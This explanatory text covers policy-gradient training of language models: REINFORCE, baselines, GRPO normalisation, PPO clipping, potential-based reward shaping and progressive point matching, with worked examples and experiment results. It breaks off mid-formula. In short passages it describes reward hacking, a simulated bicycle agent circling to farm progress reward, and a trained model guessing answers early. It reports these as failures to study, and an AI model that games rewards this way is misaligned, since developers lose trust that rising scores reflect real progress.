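# Reward shaping and approximation error in policy-gradient training of language models

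## Policy-gradient training, and where approximation enters

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring what it did, and adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, date its first large-scale use on language models to 2022, when InstructGPT learned from human preferences between responses. DeepSeek-R1 later popularized a second form, in which the reward comes from a program that checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem.

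Most of this training uses policy-gradient methods. The policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over the next token (a word or fragment of a word) given the text so far. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the expected reward fastest, and the training software estimates it from responses the model generated.

Developers normally assign one reward to a whole response. For example, a solution to a mathematics problem earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its length. Parameter updates, however, work on smaller units, usually single tokens. Developers may also reward individual steps, or give a graded score instead of pass or fail. Reward shaping means adding to or transforming the reward so that learning is faster or more stable. In each case, a convenient quantity replaces the one developers want to increase,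 and the approximation error is the difference between the two quantities or between their gradients. This error can be zero, but it can also slow training, direct it towards the wrong goal or make it collapse.

### Text generation as a sequence of choices

In reinforcement learning, a learner observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and appending that token gives the next state. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches the length limit. Yang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is the score for the whole response.

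A robot or a game-playing program faces an environment that may respond unpredictably. Here the same token added to the same text always gives the same new text, so all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. (A model that calls a search engine or runs code is an exception, because part of its next state comes from outside.)

Language-model training also almost always omits discounting, which is common in robotics and multiplies later rewards by a factor below 1 so that the learner prefers earlier rewards. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this factor is set to 1 for language models because the score applies to the finished response, and discounting would weaken the credit given to early tokens for no good reason.

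### The objective and its gradient

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives response y to prompt x, and R(x, y) for the reward. The objective is

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

where the average runs over prompts from the training set and over responses from the policy. With a pass-or-fail reward, J is simply the share of responses that pass.

The checker that compares a final answer with the answer key is not a smooth function of θ, and nobody can differentiate through it. The probabilities are smooth, though, and they are all the derivation needs. For one prompt, J is the sum over all possible responses of π(y | x) R(x, y), so its gradient is

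∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x).

That sum has far too many terms to compute. But the chain rule for the logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting this turns the sum into an average:

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)].

An average over the model's own responses is something a sample can estimate. This estimator is called REINFORCE. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient becomes

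∇J = E[Σₜ R(x, y) ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ)],

where yₜ is the token at position t and sₜ is the prompt plus everything before that token. In practice the software samples a response, scores it, finds for each token the direction in parameter space that would make the token more likely, multiplies every one of these directions by the same number R, adds them up and takes a small step.

The reward for the whole response and the token-by-token sum give the same gradient on average, so no approximation has entered yet. Any one sample is less informative, however. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single final reward on a long response makes it hard to know which tokens were responsible. Rewarding a correct solution that contains a pointless detour also reinforces the detour, and this effect averages out only over many responses.

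### Baselines, advantages and groups

With rewards of 0 and 1, plain REINFORCE never pushes a response down directly. Correct responses become more likely, while wrong ones contribute a gradient of zero. The average is right, but each batch depends heavily on which responses the model happened to produce. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

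E[b ∇log π(y | x)] = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇(Σ π(y | x)) = b ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) applies the same argument to each token, so the baseline may depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens, but not on the token being evaluated. The advantage, R − b, is how much better the response or token did than the baseline.

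A natural baseline is the policy's expected reward from the current state, called the value of that state. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for simulated robots and video games. PPO typically trains a second network, the critic, to predict this value. For language models, the critic takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that it is usually about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. The paper proposes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic by sampling a group of G responses to the same prompt and using their mean reward as the baseline.

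Take a group of four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. (Software that computes the sample standard deviation, with G − 1 in the denominator, gets 0.5 instead, and so 1.5 and −0.5.)

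The group mean is not quite a valid baseline, because it includes each response's own reward. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), on training models to write GPU code, shows that this multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, or three quarters in a group of four. Comparing each response only with the other three removes the effect, and the advantages become 1 and −1/3, 4/3 times the earlier ones. The error is harmless because the factor is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate corrects for it.

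Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of prompts, because the divisor varies from prompt to prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect for pass-or-fail rewards. The update for a prompt always points from the wrong responses towards the right ones. Its size is proportional to σ² without the division and to σ with it, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, σ² is 0.1875 for a group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.25 for an evenly split group of four, so the first group has 75% of the second's weight without the division and 87% with it. Across a training set, the division shifts weight towards prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. In the limit of large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p for each prompt, rather than the gradient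 of the success rate p.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this as a bias and drops the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO. Lambert sees a drawback in this, because a prompt that the model solves only once in many attempts may be exactly the one worth learning from, and it counts for less without the division. The disagreement is about which objective to optimize, and the mathematics shows only that the objective with the division is no longer J.

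GRPO's original formula also divides each response's contribution by its length. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.25, each token receives a penalty of −0.0025 when the response is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00025 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Long wrong answers therefore receive a smaller penalty per token than short ones, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies this as a possible cause of responses growing longer during training. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length too.

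When all the responses in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. Bay and Yearick give the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that the model solves the prompt and G is the group size. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, all the responses in a group of eight get the same reward about two times in three, almost always because all eight failed. Most samples from hard prompts are therefore wasted under a pass-or-fail reward, which is one reason to give partial credit.

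### The importance ratio and clipping

The derivation of REINFORCE assumes that the responses come from the policy being updated. Generating long responses takes time, so developers often have the model generate a large batch, split it into smaller ones and update the parameters after each. The policy that generated the responses is called the rollout policy. From the second update on, it is older than the current policy, and the distance between the two is called staleness.

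Importance sampling corrects for the difference by reweighting. For a token it uses the importance ratio

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ),

the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, its ratio is 1.25. The exact weight for a response is the product of its token ratios. PPO and GRPO apply each token's ratio separately, a substitution that Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, justify as a first-order approximation, good only while the two policies stay close.

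The quantity that the software then optimises, the sum of ρₜAₜ over tokens with Aₜ the advantage, is a surrogate objective. Its virtue is local. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the property precisely: where the current policy equals the rollout policy, the gradient of the surrogate equals the gradient of J. Away from that point the two can differ, and nothing in the surrogate itself keeps an update from moving the policy a long way. Schulman and colleagues therefore clip it, replacing each term by

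min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ),

where the clip function holds the ratio between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2.

The effect of clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. A token from the correct response above has an advantage of 0.75, and clipping doesn't affect its update while its ratio is below 1.2. At a ratio of 1.25, the unclipped term is 0.9375 and the clipped term is 0.9. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant and so has no gradient. The token's probability has already risen far enough, so the token no longer contributes to the update. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, the unclipped term is 0.525 and the clipped term is 0.6. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the update still makes the token more likely. For a token from a wrong response, which has a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes once the ratio drops below 0.8.

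Clipping adds its own error, since the clipped and unclipped objectives agree only to first order around the old policy. The upper limit also affects unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with an old probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one that started at 0.9 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.08. According to Lambert, the tokens most at risk of losing their gradient are rare but important ones, such as a key reasoning step to which the model initially assigns a low probability.

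Even without staleness, the ratio may not be exactly 1. Inference software built for speed generates the responses, while separate training software computes the gradients. The two use different numerical routines and sometimes different precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token from the same parameters. This difference is called the training–inference mismatch.

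### Bias and variance

A gradient estimate can be wrong in two ways. Bias is the difference between its average over many samples and the true gradient. Variance measures how much individual estimates scatter around that average.

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, and two possible responses, A and B. The probability of A is given by the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and is currently 0.5. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, so J = p, and the true gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 when the model samples A and −0.5 when it samples B. Multiplying this gradient by the reward minus the baseline gives the one-sample estimate of the true gradient.

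| Reward for A and B | Baseline | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Average | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.40 | 0 |

In this small example, the baseline removes all the variance without adding bias. The third row uses a blurred grader instead of the true reward, and its estimate is biased but has zero variance.

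Drawing more samples reduces the error from variance but not the error from bias. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write the mean squared error of a batch estimate as the squared bias plus the variance divided by the batch size. With n samples, this is 0.0625/n for the noisy but unbiased grader in the first row of the table, and 0.01 for the blurred grader in the third row, regardless of n. The blurred grader therefore gives the more accurate estimate with up to six samples, and the unbiased grader does with seven or more.

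Not all bias is equally bad. The third row's estimate is too small but has the right sign, and many optimisers rescale their steps so that the size of the gradient hardly matters. The fourth row points the wrong way, and a bigger batch makes it no better. For this reason Wei and colleagues compare estimates by direction. They take the cosine c of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient, and approximate the cosine to expect from a batch of size B as

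c / √(1 + ν/B),

where ν measures the noise relative to the size of the average estimate. With c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000, a batch of 1,000 responses gives about 0.64. No batch, however large, gives more than 0.9.

PPO and GRPO differ partly in how they trade bias against noise. PPO uses a critic, which can estimate an advantage for each token by using its own prediction for a later state in place of the reward that eventually arrived, a practice called bootstrapping. This makes the estimates less noisy, but any error in the critic biases them. GRPO uses only the rewards that responses received, so it avoids this bias, but its estimates are noisier and it assigns the same advantage to every token in a response.

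### Where error enters

Approximation enters policy-gradient training in three places. First, the computed reward can differ from the developers' goal, as when a checker passes a wrong answer. Second, credit can go to the wrong part of a response, so that training strengthens a useless step or weakens a sound one. Third, the gradient of the surrogate objective can differ from the gradient of J because of staleness, training–inference mismatch, clipping or a normalisation such as division by length.

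An error in the reward cannot be detected from within training, because the software may estimate the gradient of J perfectly even when J rewards the wrong thing. Misplaced credit sometimes adds only noise. For example, giving every token the same advantage assigns credit wrongly in almost every response but is right on average. Rewards for partial progress reduce that noise but can introduce bias, unless they have a special form such as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The surrogate's error differs in that it can grow during a run, as the current policy moves away from the one that generated the responses.

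### What counts as stable training

Zheng and colleagues call training stable when the training reward and benchmark scores improve steadily and the model's internal state changes smoothly. Developers can track stability with five measurements.

- **Reward:** the average score of the responses generated for training.
- **Held-out accuracy:** the share of correct answers on problems that the training set does not contain.
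- **Entropy:** how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over positions. At one position it is −Σ π log π. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. An entropy near zero means that the model has nearly stopped trying alternatives.
- **Gradient norm:** the length of the gradient vector. A sudden spike means that a few responses or tokens are about to move the parameters a long way.
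- **Divergence between the inference and training software:** the average of log(μ/π) over generated tokens, where μ is a token's probability in the inference software and π its probability in the training software for the same parameters. If the first gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the second gives 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.02. It is zero only when the two agree exactly.

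Collapse is a lasting and often sudden loss of performance, usually with an abrupt change in one of the last three measurements. Those three can look normal during reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise a reward that poorly represents the goal through behaviour that does not serve the goal. This may happen smoothly, with the reward rising while held-out accuracy falls. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook on failed training runs, lists this pattern separately from entropy collapse and recommends a different first check for it, which is to examine the reward components and the model's behaviour before the optimiser's settings.

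## Rewarding intermediate progress without changing the best policy

Partial credit gives a learner something to learn from before its first success, but sometimes the learner can collect the credit without finishing the task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress along the way. The program learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). This failure motivated a theorem about which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*).

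### Potential-based shaping

A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, which for a language model is the prompt plus the response so far. The number usually estimates how close the state is to success. When the learner moves from state s to state s', potential-based shaping adds the reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues showed that this addition keeps the optimal policies optimal, even if Φ is a poor estimate. The learner gains credit when it enters a state with a higher potential and pays the credit back when it leaves. With γ = 1, a bicycle that circles back to its starting position has earned exactly nothing.

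For an episode of finite length, the proof takes one line. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards along the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

Σₜ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it is added at the step that enters the state and subtracted at the step that leaves it. The starting potential Φ(s₀) depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it changes the return of every response to that prompt by the same amount and cannot affect which response is best. The final potential Φ(s_N) can affect which is best, because it depends on how the response ended. If the final potential is zero, the shaped objective equals the original minus a constant, which preserves the order of all policies.

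Grześ shows what goes wrong otherwise with a choice between two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting potential of zero, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. The end state with no reward therefore gets the higher shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

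The potential must be zero however an episode ends, including when it reaches a time limit. If training cuts responses off at 4,096 tokens, the text at the cut needs a potential of zero, but the same text can keep its ordinary potential in a response that continues.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that any other form of added reward may produce a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the basic result to work by Porteus in 1975 and point out that the converse relies on an assumption about the possible transitions between states. Another form of shaping can therefore be harmless in a particular language-model task, but this has to be shown separately.

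### Shaping as a baseline

Suppose a solution has three steps. The potential is 0 before the first step, 0.3 before the second, 0.7 before the third, and 0 at the end. A correct answer receives a reward of 1, a wrong one receives 0, and γ = 1.

| Step | Change in potential | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Still to come if correct | Still to come if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
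| 2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 to 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0 | | |

The totals are the same as without shaping. The failed response collects 0.7 for apparent progress and loses all of it at the end.

The last two columns show what a policy-gradient method does with these rewards. A token cannot influence rewards that came before it, so the method can weight each token by the reward still to come. Without shaping, that is the final reward R at every step. With shaping, it is

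R + Φ(s_N) − Φ(sₜ) = R − Φ(sₜ).

The potential acts as a baseline that depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens, so the approximation error is zero and only the noise changes. A potential close to the policy's expected reward, such as an accurate estimate of its chance of success, reduces the noise, but a badly chosen one can increase it.

Potential-based shaping does not help a method that uses only a response's total reward. For GRPO with one reward per response, the total rewards in the example would still be 1 and 0. If the starting potential were not zero, every response in the group would lose the same amount of reward, and subtracting the group mean would cancel the loss.

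In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved a related result for several algorithms that learn estimates of future reward. A learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with estimates based on the potential.

This works only if the method credits each step with all later rewards as well as its own. If it credited each step with only its own reward, it would reinforce steps 1 and 2 of the failed response as strongly as those of the correct one.

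### Potentials that do not end at zero

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train simulated robots with a potential learned from a small model's comparisons of images. They set the potential to zero at terminal states and cap it at 0.9 elsewhere, below the goal reward of 1. The reward for the last step into the goal is 1 minus the potential of the state before it, so the cap keeps that reward positive.

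In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress scores as the potential. They prove invariance for discounted tasks that never end, where the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, but their numerical check uses a tiny task that ends. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a value of 0.71 for the best policy. This equals the original 0.9, minus 1 for the starting potential, plus 0.81 for the discounted final potential, so the leftover term was not zero.

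The best policy stayed the same in all four tests, but a final potential of −3 would have changed it. Ignoring the starting potential, which is the same for all policies, finishing would be worth 0.9 − 2.43 = −1.53, which is less than the −1 from staying put forever.

The thinking reward of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, raises the same issue in language-model training. They trained a reward model to judge how well organised, efficient and coherent a line of reasoning is, using only pairs of responses with correct answers. During reinforcement learning they combine its score q, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, with the pass-or-fail reward R:

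r = R(0.8 + 0.2q).

A wrong answer still earns 0, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. Zhang and colleagues claim that the bonus preserves the set of optimal policies, and they derive it as potential-based shaping. In their derivation, the potential of a partial response is its thinking score if the final answer will be correct, and zero otherwise. The sum of the shaping terms telescopes, and because the starting potential is zero, it equals the final potential, which is the thinking score of the complete response.

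Grześ requires this term to be zero. If it were, the bonus would disappear and GRPO would use only the pass-or-fail reward, scaled by 0.8. The potential also depends on whether the answer will be correct, which the partial response alone does not determine.

The thinking reward changes the set of optimal policies. Under the pass-or-fail reward, all policies that always answer correctly are equally good, but the thinking reward favours those with higher thinking scores. It can also change the ranking of imperfect policies. For example, a policy with 90% accuracy and a thinking score of 0.1 earns 0.738 on average, less than the 0.784 earned by one with 80% accuracy and a score of 0.9.

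Multiplying by R keeps a policy's average reward between 80% and 100% of its accuracy, so a less accurate policy can have a higher average reward than a more accurate one only if its accuracy is more than 80% of the other's.

Compared with training on the pass-or-fail reward alone, the thinking reward raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 44.0% to 46.0% on five mathematics benchmarks and from 27.9% to 31.1% on five benchmarks of science and general reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained nearly four points on each set. The bonus distinguishes one correct response from another, which a pass-or-fail reward cannot do. The evidence that it helps comes from these experiments, not from the invariance theorem.

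### Progressive point matching

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, also keep a final potential, and do so openly. They want to train on problems that the model almost never solves, and to let failed responses keep credit for how far they got. Potential-based shaping would give those responses a total of zero.

The method needs one reference solution per problem. A language model extracts a list of reasoning points from this solution. These points are results such as a lemma, the value of an unknown or the final answer. The measure φ counts how many of them a response has reached. The count never falls as the response gets longer, because a proved lemma stays proved even if the model then follows a dead end.

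Counting points in this way would penalise a response that takes a shorter route to the answer. Fu and colleagues therefore add a shortcut rule. They arrange the points in a graph of prerequisites, and a point also counts as reached once the response has reached all the points that depend on it. Since every point in the graph leads to the final answer, a response with the right answer receives full credit, however it got there.

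Training then works as follows.

1. The model generates a group of responses to a problem.
2. The software splits each response into segments. In a task with several turns, each turn is a segment. Otherwise, the software divides the token budget into equal chunks, usually four.
3. A judge model counts the points in the text up to the end of each segment.
4. Each segment's reward is the increase in the count.
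5. GRPO's comparison within the group turns these rewards into advantages, and every token receives the advantage of its segment.

Suppose a problem has ten points, and a response's count is 2, 5, 5 and 6 after each of its four segments. Each segment earns the increase in the count, so the segments earn 2, 3, 0 and 1. If the last segment had instead reached the correct answer by a shortcut, the count would have risen from 5 to 10 and the segment would have earned 5.

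In most experiments, Fu and colleagues also add the ordinary outcome reward to every segment's reward. They subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, and they leave out responses that hit the token limit.

The judge may also introduce errors. It is instructed to check whether a statement appears in the response and to ignore whether the reasoning behind it was sound. To test the judge, Fu and colleagues gave the model increasingly long portions of the reference solution and let it continue. If φ measures progress, problems with a higher score should also have a higher success rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.856 with their judge instructions and 0.768 with a standard grading prompt.

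### How task length affects the signal

Suppose a problem needs n intermediate results, and the model obtains each with probability p once it has the prerequisites. It then solves the whole problem with probability pⁿ. Fu and colleagues ask how the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate changes with n. This ratio is the size of the estimate's mean divided by its standard deviation, both measured along one direction in parameter space.

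If a quantity is non-zero in only a small fraction q of samples, its mean is proportional to q and its standard deviation to √q, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is proportional to √q. When a reward arrives only if all n intermediate results are correct, and each is independently correct with probability p, q = pⁿ and the ratio is of order p^(n/2). The number of responses needed for a given relative accuracy grows as the inverse square of this ratio, which is p^(−n). With p = 0.8, going from 8 intermediate results to 24 multiplies the number of responses needed by about 35.

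Fu and colleagues compare this with two ways of rewarding points, in two tasks at opposite extremes of how much one step depends on another. In Multi-Countdown, the model solves n separate arithmetic puzzles, each by combining four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. In Matrix Manipulation, the model applies n operations to a matrix in sequence, so an error carries through to every later result.

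| Reward | Ratio in Multi-Countdown | Ratio in Matrix Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete success only | p^(n/2) | p^(n/2) |
| Share of points, given to the whole response | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Points, given to the turn that earned them | √n | constant |

With turn-level rewards, longer Multi-Countdown tasks give a clearer signal because each puzzle provides separate evidence. But if a chain of hard steps leads to many results that all become available together, the ratio for turn-level rewards falls as 1/√n.

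These estimates omit the baseline that GRPO uses, which matters for the middle row. In Multi-Countdown, most of the noise in that row comes from multiplying every turn's gradient by the average score. Subtracting the average removes this noise, and the ratio then stays roughly constant as n grows. In Matrix Manipulation, the ratio still falls as 1/√n. A baseline doesn't help the top row because the average reward there is already close to zero, so the exponential decline remains.

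The turn-level estimate is also biased, because it credits a turn only with the points earned in that turn. It is exact for separate puzzles, but in Matrix Manipulation an early success also makes later points possible. For p = 0.5 and a long sequence, the average turn-level gradient is half as large as the gradient of the expected share of points, according to the formulas in the paper's appendix. That error is mild, because it shrinks nearly all the important turns by the same factor. The bias is worse for a segment that does necessary groundwork without earning a point, since its own reward is zero. Adding the outcome reward to every segment gives such a segment some credit, but only when the response succeeds.

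### Experiments on synthetic tasks

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model, on Multi-Countdown, and the larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Matrix Manipulation. Each turn had a limit of 512 tokens. In both tasks, the models learned faster with turn-level rewards than with outcome rewards, and the gap widened as the tasks got longer. It widened more slowly in Matrix Manipulation, as the theory predicts.

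Unlike these tasks, GSM-Infinite lacks natural turns and exact checks of every step. It generates word problems from a graph of related quantities, and the number of operations needed sets the difficulty. The software cut each response into four chunks, and a Gemini model judged the points. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's success rates after 400 million training tokens.

| Training signal | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
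|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Likelihood of the reference solution (Verifree) | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Share of points, whole response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On short problems, the outcome reward works well, and segment-level point matching does slightly worse. At 16 operations, training with the outcome reward barely improves on the base model, while the model still learns with either form of point matching. At 24 operations, it makes substantial progress only with the segment-level form.

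Much of that progress depends on additions to the method. At 24 operations, removing the outcome reward lowered the success rate from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the base model. Fu and colleagues explain that the outcome reward helps the model learn to format its answer and finish within the token budget. Dividing by the standard deviation lowered the rate to 7.1%. Scaling the chunks to each response's length gave 14.8%, and keeping responses that hit the token limit gave 17.1%.

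### Experiments on hard mathematics

On real mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, the results were less clear. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on problems from the Polaris dataset with a limit of 8,192 tokens and tested it with a limit of 16,384. On the training problems, a single attempt succeeded 25.8% of the time after point matching and 20.3% after GRPO with outcome rewards. GRPO did better on the 2025 AIME, a competition for school students, with 56.0% against 53.5%. Point matching did better on problems from HMMT, another competition, with 37.9% against 35.4%.

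The clearest evidence for partial credit comes from POPE-hard, a set of 382 problems. Fu and colleagues selected problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts with 8,192 tokens, but solved at least once after reading part of a reference solution. On this set, they trained with the points alone, without the outcome reward. About 95% of the responses were usable for training, compared with 0.2% under outcome rewards. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's results after training with a budget of 4,096 tokens and testing with 16,384. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

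| Method | One attempt | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| POPE, which puts part of the solution in the prompt | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Points, only in the reference order | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Points, no shortcut rule | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Points with the shortcut rule | 3.5% | 14.8% |

The model learned nothing from GRPO because it almost never succeeded. Point matching raised the success rate roughly ninefold, although from a very low level. Requiring the points to appear in the reference order removed most of the benefit, perhaps because the model could not reproduce that order.

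A larger training budget of 8,192 tokens did not help much. Single attempts succeeded 3.9% of the time, and pass@8 was 12.5%. Training without the shortcut rule at this budget gave similar results, 4.1% and 11.7%. Fu and colleagues found that the model trained with the larger budget tended to guess an answer early and stop reasoning. They suspect that pressure to finish within the budget encouraged this. With 4,096 tokens, the model could not succeed, so the whole training signal came from intermediate points.

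### The limits of the equivalence proof

Fu and colleagues prove that point matching has the same optimal policies as the outcome reward, provided some policy reaches the goal with certainty. The segment rewards telescope, so their total is the final count φ(s_N). This count cannot exceed n, and under the shortcut rule it equals n exactly when the response reaches the goal. A policy therefore averages n only if it always reaches the goal, which also makes it optimal for the outcome reward.

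The conclusion can fail if no policy always succeeds. Suppose training can produce only two policies. Policy A solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches no points. Policy B never solves it but always reaches 80% of the points. A earns 50% of the maximum on average and B earns 80%, so point matching selects B. Potential-based shaping would subtract B's credit for those points at the end and rank A first.

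The assumption is easy to satisfy in a narrow sense, because for a problem with a numerical answer there is always a policy that writes down that answer. But training has to find one set of parameters that works for many problems, and it can only build on responses that the model produces. The proof does not establish how policies that sometimes fail rank against each other, and those are the policies that training compares.

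Adding the outcome reward reduces the risk. If the outcome reward counts as much as the full set of points, A earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B earns 0.8. But if A solved the problem only 30% of the time, it would earn 0.6, and B would again earn more.

Fu and colleagues suggest that maximising progress and solving the task coincide only when the token budget is ample, and that with a very small budget the best a model can do is collect partial progress. They say the budgets are mostly ample in the synthetic tasks but not in the real mathematics experiments. The gains on POPE-hard therefore come from a setting that the proof does not cover. These gains show that collecting partial progress with a small budget taught the model something useful for solving problems with a larger one.

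The proof also requires a complete graph, in which reaching the final answer makes every other point count as reached. The GSM-Infinite example in the paper has this property. For the real mathematics problems, a language model builds the graph under instructions not to let a final answer replace specific derivations or case analyses. In the accompanying worked example, the right answer accounts for nine of the ten points, and nothing replaces the remaining one, a restatement of what the problem requires. A response with the right answer but without the restatement would score nine out of ten, the same as a response that reached every point except the answer.

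## Dividing one reward among the steps or tokens of a response

Point matching needs a reference solution to create new rewards for intermediate results. Another approach divides the existing response-level reward among the steps or tokens, giving more credit to the decisive ones. In an example from *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a user asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the model answers "Yes", followed by a full sentence. A reward model gives the response 0.8. Ordinary training assigns all of that reward to the token that marks the end of the response, although the word "Yes" contributed most to the score.

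### The trajectory policy gradient theorem

In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that a single reward for the whole response gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, even if each token has a true reward that nobody knows. Their trajectory policy gradient theorem requires only that the token rewards add up to the response-level reward.

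To see why, call the true token rewards r₁, …, r_T and their sum R. Someone who knew the token rewards would weight token t by the reward still to come, Gₜ = rₜ + … + r_T. Training on the response-level reward uses R instead, and

R = (r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) + Gₜ.

The part in brackets depends only on the prompt and the tokens before position t, so it acts as a baseline. R and Gₜ therefore give the same gradient on average. For the same reason, developers who score some tokens directly can add those scores to the response's total.

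The theorem does not fully cover GRPO, because He and colleagues treat division by the standard deviation as only a change in learning rate, whereas in GRPO it changes the objective. The theorem also does not correct an incomplete reward. If a checker ignores flawed reasoning, its score is not the sum of token rewards that penalise flawed reasoning.

He and colleagues also derive how much credit each token should get. Let V(sₜ) be the expected reward before the model writes token t, and V(sₜ₊₁) the expected reward just after. A near-optimal weight for the token is

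Aₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

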